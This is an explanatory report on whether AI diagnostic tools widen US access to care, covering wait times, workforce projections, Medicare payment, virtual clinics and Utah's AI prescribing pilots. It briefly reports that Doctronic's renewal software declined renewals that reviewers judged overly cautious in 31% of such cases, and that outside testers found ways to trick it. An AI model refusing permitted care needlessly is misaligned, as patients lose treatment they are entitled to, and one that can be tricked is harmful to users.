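# AI diagnostic tools and access to care in the United States: capacity, throughput and provider incentives

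## Access to care in the United States, and the AI tools and payments involved

Access to care means being able to get the care you need on time, somewhere you can get to and at a price you can afford. Many people in the United States lack this access. New patients wait weeks for a first appointment, some counties have no primary care doctor, and more than a quarter of adults delay or skip care because of the cost. Clinics and hospitals are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) tools that read scans, flag patients at risk, suggest diagnoses and write up visits. A few tools produce a diagnosis without a clinician reviewing the case.

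If AI diagnostic tools save clinicians time, practices could use that time to see people who are now waiting for care. They could also use it to shorten visits and fill the schedule, or use the tools to bill more for the patients they already see. The outcome depends a good deal on the kind of tool and on how the practice is paid.

### What people lack

The usual figure for appointment waits comes from AMN Healthcare's *2025 Survey of Physician Appointment Wait Times* (2025). The company supplies hospitals with doctors, so it has a commercial interest in reports of shortages, but its method is simple enough to judge. In January and February 2025, its researchers contacted 1,391 physician offices in 15 large metropolitan areas and asked for the first open appointment for a new patient with a routine need, such as a physical or a skin check. The average wait was 31 days, up from 26 in 2022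 and 21 in 2004. Obstetrician-gynecologists had the longest average wait, at almost 42 days, and orthopedic surgeons had the shortest, at 12. The average for family doctors was 23.5 days.

Part of the latest rise occurred because AMN Healthcare added gastroenterology, where the wait averages 40 days, to its survey in 2025. The other five specialties average about 29 days, an increase of roughly 13% since 2022 rather than the 19% the company reports. The figures for single cities are based on about 10 to 30 offices per specialty and vary considerably from one survey to the next, and none of them covers a rural area.

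Boston had the longest average wait of the 15 cities, at 67 days, even though Massachusetts has more practicing physicians per resident than any other state.

Forecasts of the US physician shortage vary widely. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that tracks the health workforce, subtracts projected supply from projected demand and expresses the gap in full-time physicians. Its *Physician Workforce* (2024) put the shortage at 187,130 in 2037. A year later, its *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) put it at 141,160 in 2038. Most of this drop of about 46,000 must come from revisions to the model and its data, because neither the number of physicians treating patients (about 839,000 in 2023) nor the population's needs can change fast enough to explain it.

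In 2024, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals and argues for more spending on training, projected a shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. *The National Physician Shortage* (2025) gives the low end of the projected range as 13,500. The AAMC has since rebuilt its model. In *Annual Address on the State of the Physician Workforce*, Dill (2025), its director of workforce studies, reported new upper estimates for 2050 of 155,000 too few physicians in primary care and 174,000 too few in the specialties. Dill stressed that the scenarios behind the projections are not predictions. They depend on how many residency places Congress pays for and how much work passes to nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

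That second assumption matters a great deal. HRSA's *State of the Primary Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) forecasts a shortage of 70,610 primary care physicians and a surplus of 72,910 nurse practitioners in 2038. A model published in May 2026 by the McKinsey Health Institute and West Health projects that the primary care gap will shrink but last until 2050, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Could the primary care workforce finally see relief?*. The size of the doctor shortage depends on who else may do a doctor's work, which is also why AI is relevant to it.

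The best national measures of distance as a barrier to care are counts of places without enough clinicians. In December 2025, about 92 million people, roughly 27% of the population, lived in areas that HRSA designates as short of primary care, and most of those areas are rural. In 2023, 7.2% of counties had no primary care physician. The federal standard is low, at one physician for every 3,500 people, so 15,628 more doctors in the right places would remove every designation. The shortfall is larger when measured against expected demand, and it is worst outside cities. HRSA projects that in 2038 supply will meet 83% of the demand for primary care physicians in metropolitan areas and 61% elsewhere. HRSA counts even more people, 137 million, in areas short of mental health care. Telehealth saves some patients the trip, but Medicare patients made only 6.7 million telehealth visits in 2024, down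 from 28.3 million in the first year of the pandemic.

Cost keeps more people from care than shortage maps suggest. In 2023, 28% of adults delayed or went without care because of cost, and 45% worried about paying their medical bills, according to federal survey data that Dill presented. Dill also cited estimates that another 14.2 million people could be uninsured in 2034. Even people with insurance can have trouble getting care, because doctors choose which insurance to accept. In the 15 cities, AMN Healthcare found that 82% of offices accepted Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65, and 53% accepted Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. Among dermatologists, 26% accepted Medicaid.

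Two federal surveys that Dill cited differ widely on how many people lack a regular doctor or clinic. In one, 11% of adults had no usual source of care in 2023. In the other, 84 million people, about a quarter of the population, had none in 2022. The difference probably comes from the surveys' questions and what they count as a usual source, so either figure should be cited with the name of its survey.

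Software that saves clinicians time can directly affect how much care is available and how long patients wait. By itself, it does not help a patient who cannot pay the bill, or a Medicaid patient whose nearest dermatologist does not take Medicaid.

### The tools, sorted by what they do to a clinician's time

Most medical AI is clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician an alert, reading, risk score or recommendation about a particular patient. Image and signal readers, the most familiar kind, mark what looks abnormal in a scan, heart tracing or skin photograph, or move urgent cases to the front of the queue. The specialist still reads the image, so the tool saves time only if it speeds up the reading or lets one specialist do what used to take two.

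Alerts and risk scores run in the background on the electronic record and estimate, for example, a hospital patient's chance of developing sepsis. They tend to add work at first, since somebody has to respond to each alert, and any saving comes later, from catching illness early. With diagnostic chat systems, a clinician describes a case and gets back possible diagnoses or next steps. This may replace a literature search or add another opinion to check.

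All of these are normally assistive AI, meaning that a clinician must review the output before anyone acts on it. This review is the safeguard, but it takes time, so a doctor who checks every suggestion carefully saves little. Barely checking them saves much more time but exposes the doctor to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Autonomous AI makes the diagnosis or treatment decision without a clinician reviewing each case. The standard example is the diabetic eye exam, in which a staff member at a primary care clinic photographs the patient's retina and the software reports whether it finds disease. No eye specialist looks at the picture, so the number of exams does not depend on specialists' hours, although a patient with a positive result still needs to see a specialist.

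Ambient scribes turn the conversation during a visit into a draft clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. They do not diagnose, but they are included here because researchers have measured their effect on visits and revenue better than that of any other AI tool. They also take over a task that takes up part of nearly every doctor's working day. Because the note is the evidence for the bill, a tool that writes fuller notes can change what a practice charges even if the doctor sees the same patients.

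The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, puts the share who use AI in their practices at 81%. The full results, in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), support a lower figure of 72%, the share with at least one AI use in their practice. The other 9% were unsure which AI uses their practice offered, so counting them as users is questionable. Even on the stricter count, use grew very fast, from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. Physicians volunteered for the survey and reported their own use, so it may overstate use somewhat.

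Physicians use AI mostly for reading and writing. In the AMA survey, 39% used it to summarize research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024. Thirty percent used it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% two years earlier. The survey has no separate category for AI scribes and groups visit notes with billing codes, so the results don't show how many physicians use AI for visit notes alone.

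### How a visit turns into money

Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays for each visit, test or procedure. Medicare's prices are public, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, explains how they are calculated in its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026). Medicare gives every service a number of relative value units (RVUs), which cover the clinician's work, the expense of running a practice and malpractice insurance. It adjusts the units for local costs and multiplies the total by a dollar rate, the conversion factor. The 2026 rate is $33.40 for most clinicians and $33.57 for those who take part in certain payment models that hold them accountable for cost and quality. Many private insurers base their own prices on the same units.

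An ordinary office visit has several billing levels, and the clinician picks one according to how complex the medical decisions were or how much time the visit took. The ophthalmologists' association AAO (2026) lists the national rates for a patient whom the practice already knows:

| Visit level (billing code) | RVUs | Medicare payment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (99212) | 1.78 | $59.45 |
| Level 3 (99213) | 2.85 | $95.19 |
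| Level 4 (99214) | 4.06 | $135.61 |
| Level 5 (99215) | 5.76 | $192.39 |

A level 3 visit therefore pays $95.19, which is 2.85 units times $33.40. A first visit pays more. The American Urological Association (AUA) lists $117.57 for a new patient seen for 30 to 44 minutes, based on 3.52 units, exactly half of which are for practice expense. The clinician's payment for the same visit drops to $71.48 in a hospital outpatient department, because the hospital bears most of the overhead.

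The payments in the table largely explain why AI's effect on access is hard to predict. A doctor who uses saved time to see one more level 3 patient brings in another $95.19 and takes one person off the waiting list. Billing a visit that would have happened anyway at level 4 instead of level 3 brings in another $40.42, so three such changes bring in more than the extra patient without shortening the waiting list.

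The higher code may be correct. Doctors in a hurry write thin notes and may bill less than their work justifies, in which case a better note corrects an underpayment. If the visit did not merit level 4, the practice is upcoding, which means billing a higher code than the care justifies. Both raise coding intensity, the average severity or complexity of patients and visits as reflected in the billed codes, so the total alone does not show whether the increase comes from corrections or upcoding.

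The price of a unit will fall in 2027, when the main conversion factor drops to $32.63 and the one for clinicians in the qualifying payment models drops to $32.95, according to *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026). Most of the 2.31% cut comes from the end of a one-year increase that Congress granted for 2026, according to *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organization KFF. The level 3 visit would pay $93.00 if its units stayed the same. A practice would have to bill about 2.4% more units, through more visits or higher codes, to take in the same amount from Medicare.

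Under capitation, the payer gives the practice, or a larger group, a fixed amount per patient for a period, whatever care the patient uses. At an illustrative $50 a month, a patient brings in $600 a year whether they make ten visits or none. An extra visit brings in no more money and takes staff time, while having a nurse settle a problem by message saves money. Billing codes still affect revenue because payers commonly raise the fixed amount for patients whose recorded diagnoses make them look sicker.

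An accountable care organization (ACO) falls between these arrangements. It is a group of providers that shares in savings, and sometimes losses, on the total cost of its patients' care. In Medicare's main ACO program, members still bill fee-for-service during the year. Medicare then compares its spending on the group's patients with a target. If spending is far enough below the target and the group meets its quality standards, the group receives part of the difference. CMS reports that 75% of the program's 476 ACOs earned such payments for 2024, totaling $4.1 billion, or about $11 million per group that earned one. CMS estimates Medicare's net savings at about $2.5 billion, measured against projected spending rather than spending on similar patients outside the program, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the projection. An extra visit to a doctor in an ACO still brings in a fee right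 away, while any reward for avoiding one comes later and goes to the whole group.

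## The case that AI will bring care to more people

Optimists argue that AI can bring care to more people because copying a program costs almost nothing, while training a doctor takes at least seven years of medical school and residency. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, who has written a book on AI in health care, is cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a "golden age" of medicine, as Walker and Gorenstein report in *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’* (2026). He is cautious because he watched hospital leaders and technology companies bungle the move to electronic records two decades ago. He takes the quick spread of ambient scribes as a sign that the industry has learned something since.

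*Primary Care Shortages Are Driving Patients to AI* (Gardner and Singer, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blames the shortages on policy. Gardner and Singer argue that licensing laws stop nurse practitioners and physician assistants from doing routine work they are trained to do, and that insurers' prices draw doctors into better-paid specialties. Patients who can't get an appointment then ask a chatbot. Gardner and Singer expect AI to free clinicians for complex cases and to give people in remote places advice at any hour, even offline, because anyone can download an open model.

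Much of the evidence that proponents offer concerns the value of primary care doctors. They cite research that links one more primary care doctor per 10,000 people to a nearly two-month increase in life expectancy, but nobody knows how much of that benefit software could supply. They also describe a man whose nerve condition went undiagnosed through 50 years of specialist visits until a chatbot identified it, but one success doesn't show how often chatbots mislead people. And if licensing causes the shortage, states could address it without AI by letting the projected surplus of nurse practitioners do more of the work.

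AI could widen access by helping each clinician see more patients, for example by taking histories or writing notes. It could also move diagnosis to places where patients already go, as the autonomous eye exam does for people with diabetes. The most ambitious hope is that software will handle some cases without taking any clinician time.

Assistive AI can raise the number of patients a clinic sees, but that number is still limited by how many doctors it has. Suppose a doctor spends 15 minutes on each visit and sees four patients an hour. If AI saves three of those minutes, the doctor can see five. If AI does everything except a two-minute check, the doctor can approve 30 cases an hour instead of four, but the clinic still needs another doctor for the next 30.

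### Virtual clinics that keep the doctor

Health systems are mostly buying assistive AI tools. In *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps*, Shryock (2026) reports that Tampa General Hospital in Florida plans to open a virtual primary care service with the company K Health in early 2027. Patients will be able to book visits from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. every day. K Health's AI will ask about their symptoms and history before a physician from the hospital's medical group, who will already know the answers, sees them online. Patients who need a lab test, a specialist or an in-person examination will go to the hospital's wider network. Mayo Clinic, Mass General Brigham, Cedars-Sinai and Penn Medicine also work with K Health.

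Florida's health department reports primary care shortages in all or part of 66 of the state's 67 counties, and nearly seven million Floridians live in federally designated shortage areas. A service like Tampa General's could help someone who lives two hours from a clinic or can't leave work during the day. But a health system could offer online visits and evening hours without AI. The software's contribution is the time it saves on intake, and the number of extra patients depends on how many physicians staff the service. If Tampa General moves those physicians from clinics that already have waiting lists, longer waits at those clinics will offset some of the gain.

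In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations in AI-Assisted Virtual Urgent Care Visits* (Annals of Internal Medicine, 2025), Zeltzer and colleagues evaluated K Health's advice in 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai's virtual urgent care service in Los Angeles from the summer of 2024. The patients were adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. In each visit, the AI proposed a diagnosis and a plan, and a physician then made the decision.

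The AI's recommendation matched the treating doctor's decision in 57% of visits. Physicians who reviewed the cases rated the AI's recommendation optimal in 77% of visits and the doctor's decision optimal in 67%. They scored the two equally in about two-thirds of visits, the AI higher in 21%, and the doctor higher in 11%.

K Health paid for the study, and the reviewers knew which advice came from the AI. The treating doctors could see the AI's suggestions, but the researchers don't know which doctors looked at them. The more important limitation for access is that the study covered only visits in which the AI was confident enough to recommend something. The results therefore suggest that software could handle simple complaints that it recognizes well. They don't show what would happen if nobody checked the software, because a doctor made the final decision in every visit.

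### How well software diagnoses harder cases

Microsoft has tested AI on much harder problems. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated encounters. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A program called the gatekeeper has the case file and releases a finding only in reply to a direct question. The researchers scored both the final diagnosis and the cost of the visits and tests.

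MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of physicians who propose possible diagnoses and choose the next question or test. It can run on models from different companies. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes testing models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and other families on the same cases.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science that compared the system with generalist physicians. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on more typical emergency cases the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. The emergency cases are more relevant to access, because few people on a waiting list have a disease rare enough to be written up in a journal.

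Simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work. A gatekeeper gives clear answers from a complete file, whereas a patient may forget a medicine, play down their drinking or describe a pain badly. Nobody has to feel an abdomen or notice that someone looks ill. The journal's cases also all have known diagnoses, whereas in primary care many symptoms pass without one, and a good doctor often does well to wait. A generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist, so the 36% understates how many of these cases the health system would eventually solve, though the referral might take weeks.

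Another Science study, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, was closer to medical practice (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). In one experiment, the researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of actual emergency patients and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and hospital admission. The model matched and often outperformed the doctors.

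These patients had already received treatment, so the model worked from what clinicians had asked and written down, and its answers did not affect anyone's care. Still, the results make it hard to argue that poor diagnostic reasoning is what keeps AI from seeing patients alone. The evidence is weaker on what happens when software collects the information itself and then acts on it. Utah has begun to test that, starting with a much easier task than diagnosis.

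### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's commerce department, can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Its first medical partner was Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

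The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software matches the name and checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a newer prescription. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it has side effects, and about the patient's other medicines, allergies, recent illness and lab tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise the case goes to a doctor, as it does whenever the patient asks for one. The software can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

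The original list had 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a paper in JAMA Health Forum. Most are common medicines for long-term conditions, such as lisinopril for blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression and albuterol for asthma. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. A physician told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer, and that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. The state has removed two drugs, flecainide for irregular heartbeats and the sedative butalbital.

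Doctors' involvement is supposed to shrink in stages. Under the original terms, a Utah physician had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. Physicians would check the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterward, and then a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The state has since tightened the first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Physicians must now approve 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, and the office must agree, before that group can skip advance approval. If the groups match the drug list's classes, of which there are at least nine, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can move to the next stage.

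Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. Counting approval by either physician, agreement was 97%. When the AI declined to renew for clinical reasons, reviewers thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time.

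The 97% agreement rate is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but never lower it. Even so, in about 3% of the cases the AI would have approved, neither physician found the renewal appropriate based on the information collected. Those cases make up roughly two in every 100 requests, and without advance review the renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. The reviewers work for Doctronic, and the sample is small.

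The 91% figure is hard to interpret because doctors also disagree with one another. According to State of Utah slides prepared for the medical board, the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and the risk in the disputed cases was generally mild. Utah nevertheless requires a higher rate from another company, Legion Health. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 renewals and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's agreement lists how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no required rate.

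About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the software had found vulnerabilities, though the office thought its guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had anecdotes about service in several languages and at any hour, but no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

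One supporter told Medical Economics (2026) that a patient whose blood pressure medicine runs out three weeks before the next open appointment may skip doses and risk a stroke. A $4 renewal from Doctronic at midnight would plausibly solve that problem. It wouldn't help someone who has never had a diagnosis, because the software can only renew an earlier prescription. And as long as a physician approves every request, the pilot moves some of the work from the patient's own doctor to Doctronic's without reducing the total much.

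Doctors' organizations have objected. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement late, and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) responded by citing the safeguards and promised to involve the board more. The board and the AI office have since formed a working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, urged the board to press for physician oversight. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist on the editorial board of Drug Topics (2026), thought it unwise to let AI authorize renewals at all, especially for mental health drugs.

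Much of this dispute is about what to compare the software with. It has less information than a careful doctor who knows the patient and has the chart open. But Doctronic points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and a long set of questions is an improvement on that. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, taking into account how doctors ordinarily handle renewals. Its slides for the board list stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

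### A first prescription without an office visit

Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because the software makes a diagnosis and starts treatment. Adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne submit facial images and answer structured questions, and the AI picks from a fixed set of treatments. The pilot is due to end on October 5, 2027 (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

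The state chose acne, for which a mistake would rarely do lasting damage. The AI may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't order pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the drugs. Patients can ask for a free online consultation with a doctor at any hour.

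Accounts of the review stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each prescription for the first 100 patients, daily checks for the next 500, and then a weekly sample. The state's Q&A describes a process that is stricter at the start and looser later. Two independent Utah physicians must approve every early prescription. To move on, the company needs at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI over hundreds of cases, with no failures to stop when the rules require it. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, and later check at least 10% each month. The state's version is the safer guide because the state has to approve each move to the next stage.

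Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real-world cases, which would narrowly clear the state's threshold. The company hopes to give dermatologists more time for patients who may have skin cancer. That could help, given how few dermatologists take Medicaid, but only if mild acne now takes up a meaningful share of their appointments. At first the pilot may use more physician time than ordinary visits, because two doctors will check a decision that one would normally make. Any time savings will come in the sampling stage, when most prescriptions go out without a doctor reading them.

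Utah approved two more pilots at about the same time, both of which could eventually work without human review, as Vaidya reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programs for women. Neither pilot had begun by early October.

### Who answers for a mistake, and what the law allows

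When software acts alone and harms someone, the patient needs to know whom to hold responsible. Utah therefore requires a licensed physician's name on every prescription and requires the company to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI errors or to insure itself. Companies generally can't use their terms of service to escape liability for medical harm, and patients keep the right to sue.

Under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division won't enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber. That is hard to reconcile with the state's published answers, which describe the standards for licensed professionals as "untouched". The exemption makes some sense, since a doctor can't catch an error in a case they never saw. But it leaves most of the incentive to prevent mistakes with the company and its insurer. An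 insurer that doubts the software can demand more human review, which brings back the cost of clinicians' time.

Federal law is less settled. Neither state nor federal law technically lets AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signaled it didn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. Gerke asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began, and whether anyone other than a licensed human may prescribe the drugs. Utah's AI office agrees that its agreements cover only state law.

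The permissions are also temporary. Each Utah pilot initially lasts up to 12 months, and the state can grant up to two one-year extensions. It can end an agreement at any time. Doctronic has talked with regulators in Arizona, and its co-founder Matt Pavelle mentions similar programs in Texas and Wyoming. A national service would need many such deals or permanent changes in state law, and would still depend on the FDA.

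Gardner and Singer would loosen the FDA's rules. The agency regulates software according to its intended use, so a program that gives general health information can avoid review, while one that gives individual medical guidance may count as a device. They argue that developers deliberately keep their products vague to avoid being regulated as devices, and that patients get less useful advice as a result. But the same rule gives companies that want to advise individuals a reason to test whether their advice is sound. How much testing is worth the delay depends on the risk, so advice about blood thinners calls for more than advice about acne cream.

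### People who already ask a chatbot

Many people already use AI for health advice without waiting for regulators. In a KFF poll from June 2024, about one in six adults, and one in four of those under 30, said they used AI chatbots at least once a month for health information and advice. Doctronic says it had handled more than 14 million chats by the time it applied to Utah.

These figures measure demand, but not what people did after the chat. People get care sooner if a chatbot persuades them to take chest pain to an emergency room, but may lose months if it reassures them about a changing mole. The effect also depends on what they would otherwise have done. People who skip care because of its cost may have no other source of advice, so even fairly good advice from a free chatbot is valuable to them. People with a doctor and good insurance lose more if the chatbot persuades them to stay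 home, because they would probably have seen the doctor otherwise.

A chatbot that sends people to care also increases demand for it. Doctronic's free service offers users a paid video visit with a physician at the end of the conversation. The visit improves access for a patient who would have ignored a serious symptom, but it still takes a doctor's time.

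## The case that AI will be used to see patients faster or bill more

Some doubt that the time AI saves will go to patients. Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients* (2026) describes a debate among doctors in November 2026 at HLTH, a health technology conference in Las Vegas. Carolyn Jasik, associate chief clinical officer at the technology company Verily Health, expected AI to bring doctors closer to their patients by taking over paperwork. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who manages programs at the federal health research agency ARPA-H, doubted that a health system would spend the freed time on longer conversations, asking, "What is the incentive for that?"

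Jasik largely conceded the point. "Our reimbursement system is the problem," she said, and predicted a two-tier system in which some patients pay out of pocket for more of a clinician's time. This is close to Warraich's objection, because patients would only need to buy more time if insurance didn't cover it.

The skeptics' argument has five steps:

1. Insurers pay providers for each service.
2. AI cuts the time a service takes.
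3. Nobody pays for a longer conversation.
4. Practices therefore use the freed time for more visits or higher bills.
5. The attention each patient gets doesn't improve, and may fall.

Some doctors' groups share the concern. The American College of Physicians published an ethics paper on AI in August, which it announced in *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026). The College wants doctors to spend the time AI saves with their patients, and warns against expecting them to see more patients instead, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). DPC News' *How AI is NOT helping those doctors left in the system* predicts that any time doctors get back will go to seeing more patients. The site serves doctors who charge a monthly fee instead of billing insurers, and longer visits are a large part of what they sell.

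Nurses object more to how managers use the technology. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former advice nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a health system based in California, said that nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call routinely face criticism or a performance meeting. They said that software predicts each day whether they are being unproductive, and that AI has rated their empathy and tone of voice. One nurse, afraid for her monthly score, cut short a call with a woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess staff and says that humans oversee its tools. The California Nurses Association, which bargains for 25,000 Kaiser nurses, was about to negotiate a new contract when the article appeared.

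Kaiser doesn't fit the first step of the argument well. It sells insurance as well as providing care, so most of its income is fixed in advance and an extra call brings in little, though shorter calls would still save on wages. If the nurses are right, pressure for speed doesn't depend on fee-for-service, and AI can add to that pressure by measuring workers as well as by saving them time.

### What 40 saved minutes are worth

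Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and spends 20 minutes on each, including the note. AI saves two minutes per visit, or 40 minutes a day. All the patients are on Medicare, and the doctor normally bills each visit at level 3, based on the complexity of the decisions. At 2026 rates, the doctor brings in $1,903.80 a day. The table shows what the doctor could add to that.

| Use of the saved time | Patients seen | Added payment per day |
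|---|---|---|
| Two more follow-up visits of 18 minutes | 22 | $190.38 |
| One new patient for 30 minutes | 21 | $117.57 |
| Twelve more minutes for each of three patients, billed at level 4 | 20 | $121.26 |
| Two more minutes for every patient | 20 | $0 |
| Going home 40 minutes earlier | 20 | $0 |
| Going home earlier and billing five visits at level 4 because of fuller notes | 20 | $202.10 |

Two more follow-up visits raise the day's income by $190.38, or 10%, but the practice keeps less than that because the visits need a room and staff. Listening to each patient for two more minutes adds no income. Billing five visits at higher codes brings in slightly more than the two extra visits, without the added room and staff costs.

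A doctor who bills by time can charge for level 4 after spending 30 minutes on a patient that day, including the note. Medicare therefore pays more when a doctor spends twelve more minutes with a few patients, but not when the doctor spends two more minutes with everyone, so the claim that nobody pays for a longer conversation is too strong. Bobby DuPre, who oversees clinical information systems for FMOL Health's outpatient groups, told Advisory Board (2026) that a scribe's fuller note may show that a visit was long enough for level 4 or 5, and that this is one way scribes raise health care costs.

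The fees also give practices little reason to take new patients from the waiting list. A 30-minute first visit pays about $3.92 a minute, compared with $5.29 for an 18-minute follow-up. A practice trying to maximize immediate revenue would fill its new openings with existing patients. A new patient may return for years, which partly makes up for the difference.

Forty minutes is a generous assumption. *Are AI tools making clinicians more productive?* (Harrop, 2026) cites an editorial that put the time saved by scribes at roughly seven to 22 minutes a day. Saving a minute or two between patients doesn't create an appointment until someone rebuilds the schedule. The actual income gains also look small. *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports a University of California, San Francisco estimate that scribes brought in $3,044 more Medicare revenue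 per physician per year. By comparison, two extra visits a day would bring in about $42,000 over 220 working days.

Some of the time may go to work the table leaves out. A clinician at Johns Hopkins told Medical Economics (2026) that messages from patients had risen 30% to 40% since AI tools became available to patients. Answering them takes about a fifth of his administrative time outside the clinic.

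### What pushes practices toward more visits

Most doctors in large health systems are employees, so their incentives depend on how they are paid as well as on what insurers pay the system. *Physician Compensation Arrangements and Financial Performance Incentives in US Health Systems* (Reid, Tom and colleagues, 2022) covered 31 physician organizations in 22 health systems, using data from 2017 to 2019. In 84% of the pay plans for primary care doctors and 93% of those for specialists, pay depended at least partly on the volume of services. In those plans, volume-based pay made up an average of 68% of a primary care doctor's pay and 74% of a specialist's.

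Rewards for access and patient experience were much smaller. Seven of the 31 organizations paid primary care doctors for improving access, which made up 1.5% of their pay on average. About half paid for patient satisfaction or experience, which averaged 2.8% of pay. When an employer measures volume in RVUs, a doctor can also earn more by billing higher codes for the same patients.

Changing how insurers pay an organization may not change what it rewards its doctors for. Reid and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of an organization's revenue that came from fee-for-service and the share of its doctors' pay that depended on volume. Only 15 organizations reported their revenue, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship, and the sample included only nonprofits in four states. Still, a doctor in an organization that receives fixed payments can have a personal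 reason to fit in more visits even when the organization doesn't.

Employers also want the tools to pay for themselves. In May 2026, the Medical Group Management Association, which represents practice managers, asked practice leaders whether AI had made their clinicians more productive. Of the 257 who answered, 46% said yes and 27% said no. Harrop reports that several of the disappointed leaders had seen less documentation time and burnout but no increase in visits. Harrop adds that practices often need extra visits or revenue to justify continued spending on AI.

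Consolidation changes who decides how to use the time AI saves. A doctor who owns a practice can choose to go home at five and accept the lower income, but an employed doctor may have to meet a target set by someone else. Vamsi Varra, a dermatologist in the San Francisco Bay Area, blames financial interests for pushing doctors into larger organizations and favoring patient volume over proper care. In Steinhorn (2026), *I Interviewed A Doctor About A.I. In Health Care*, he worries that the same interests will use AI to gain more power. Varra started his own telehealth service to escape that pressure. In June, the AMA adopted a policy against corporate control of medical decisions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*.

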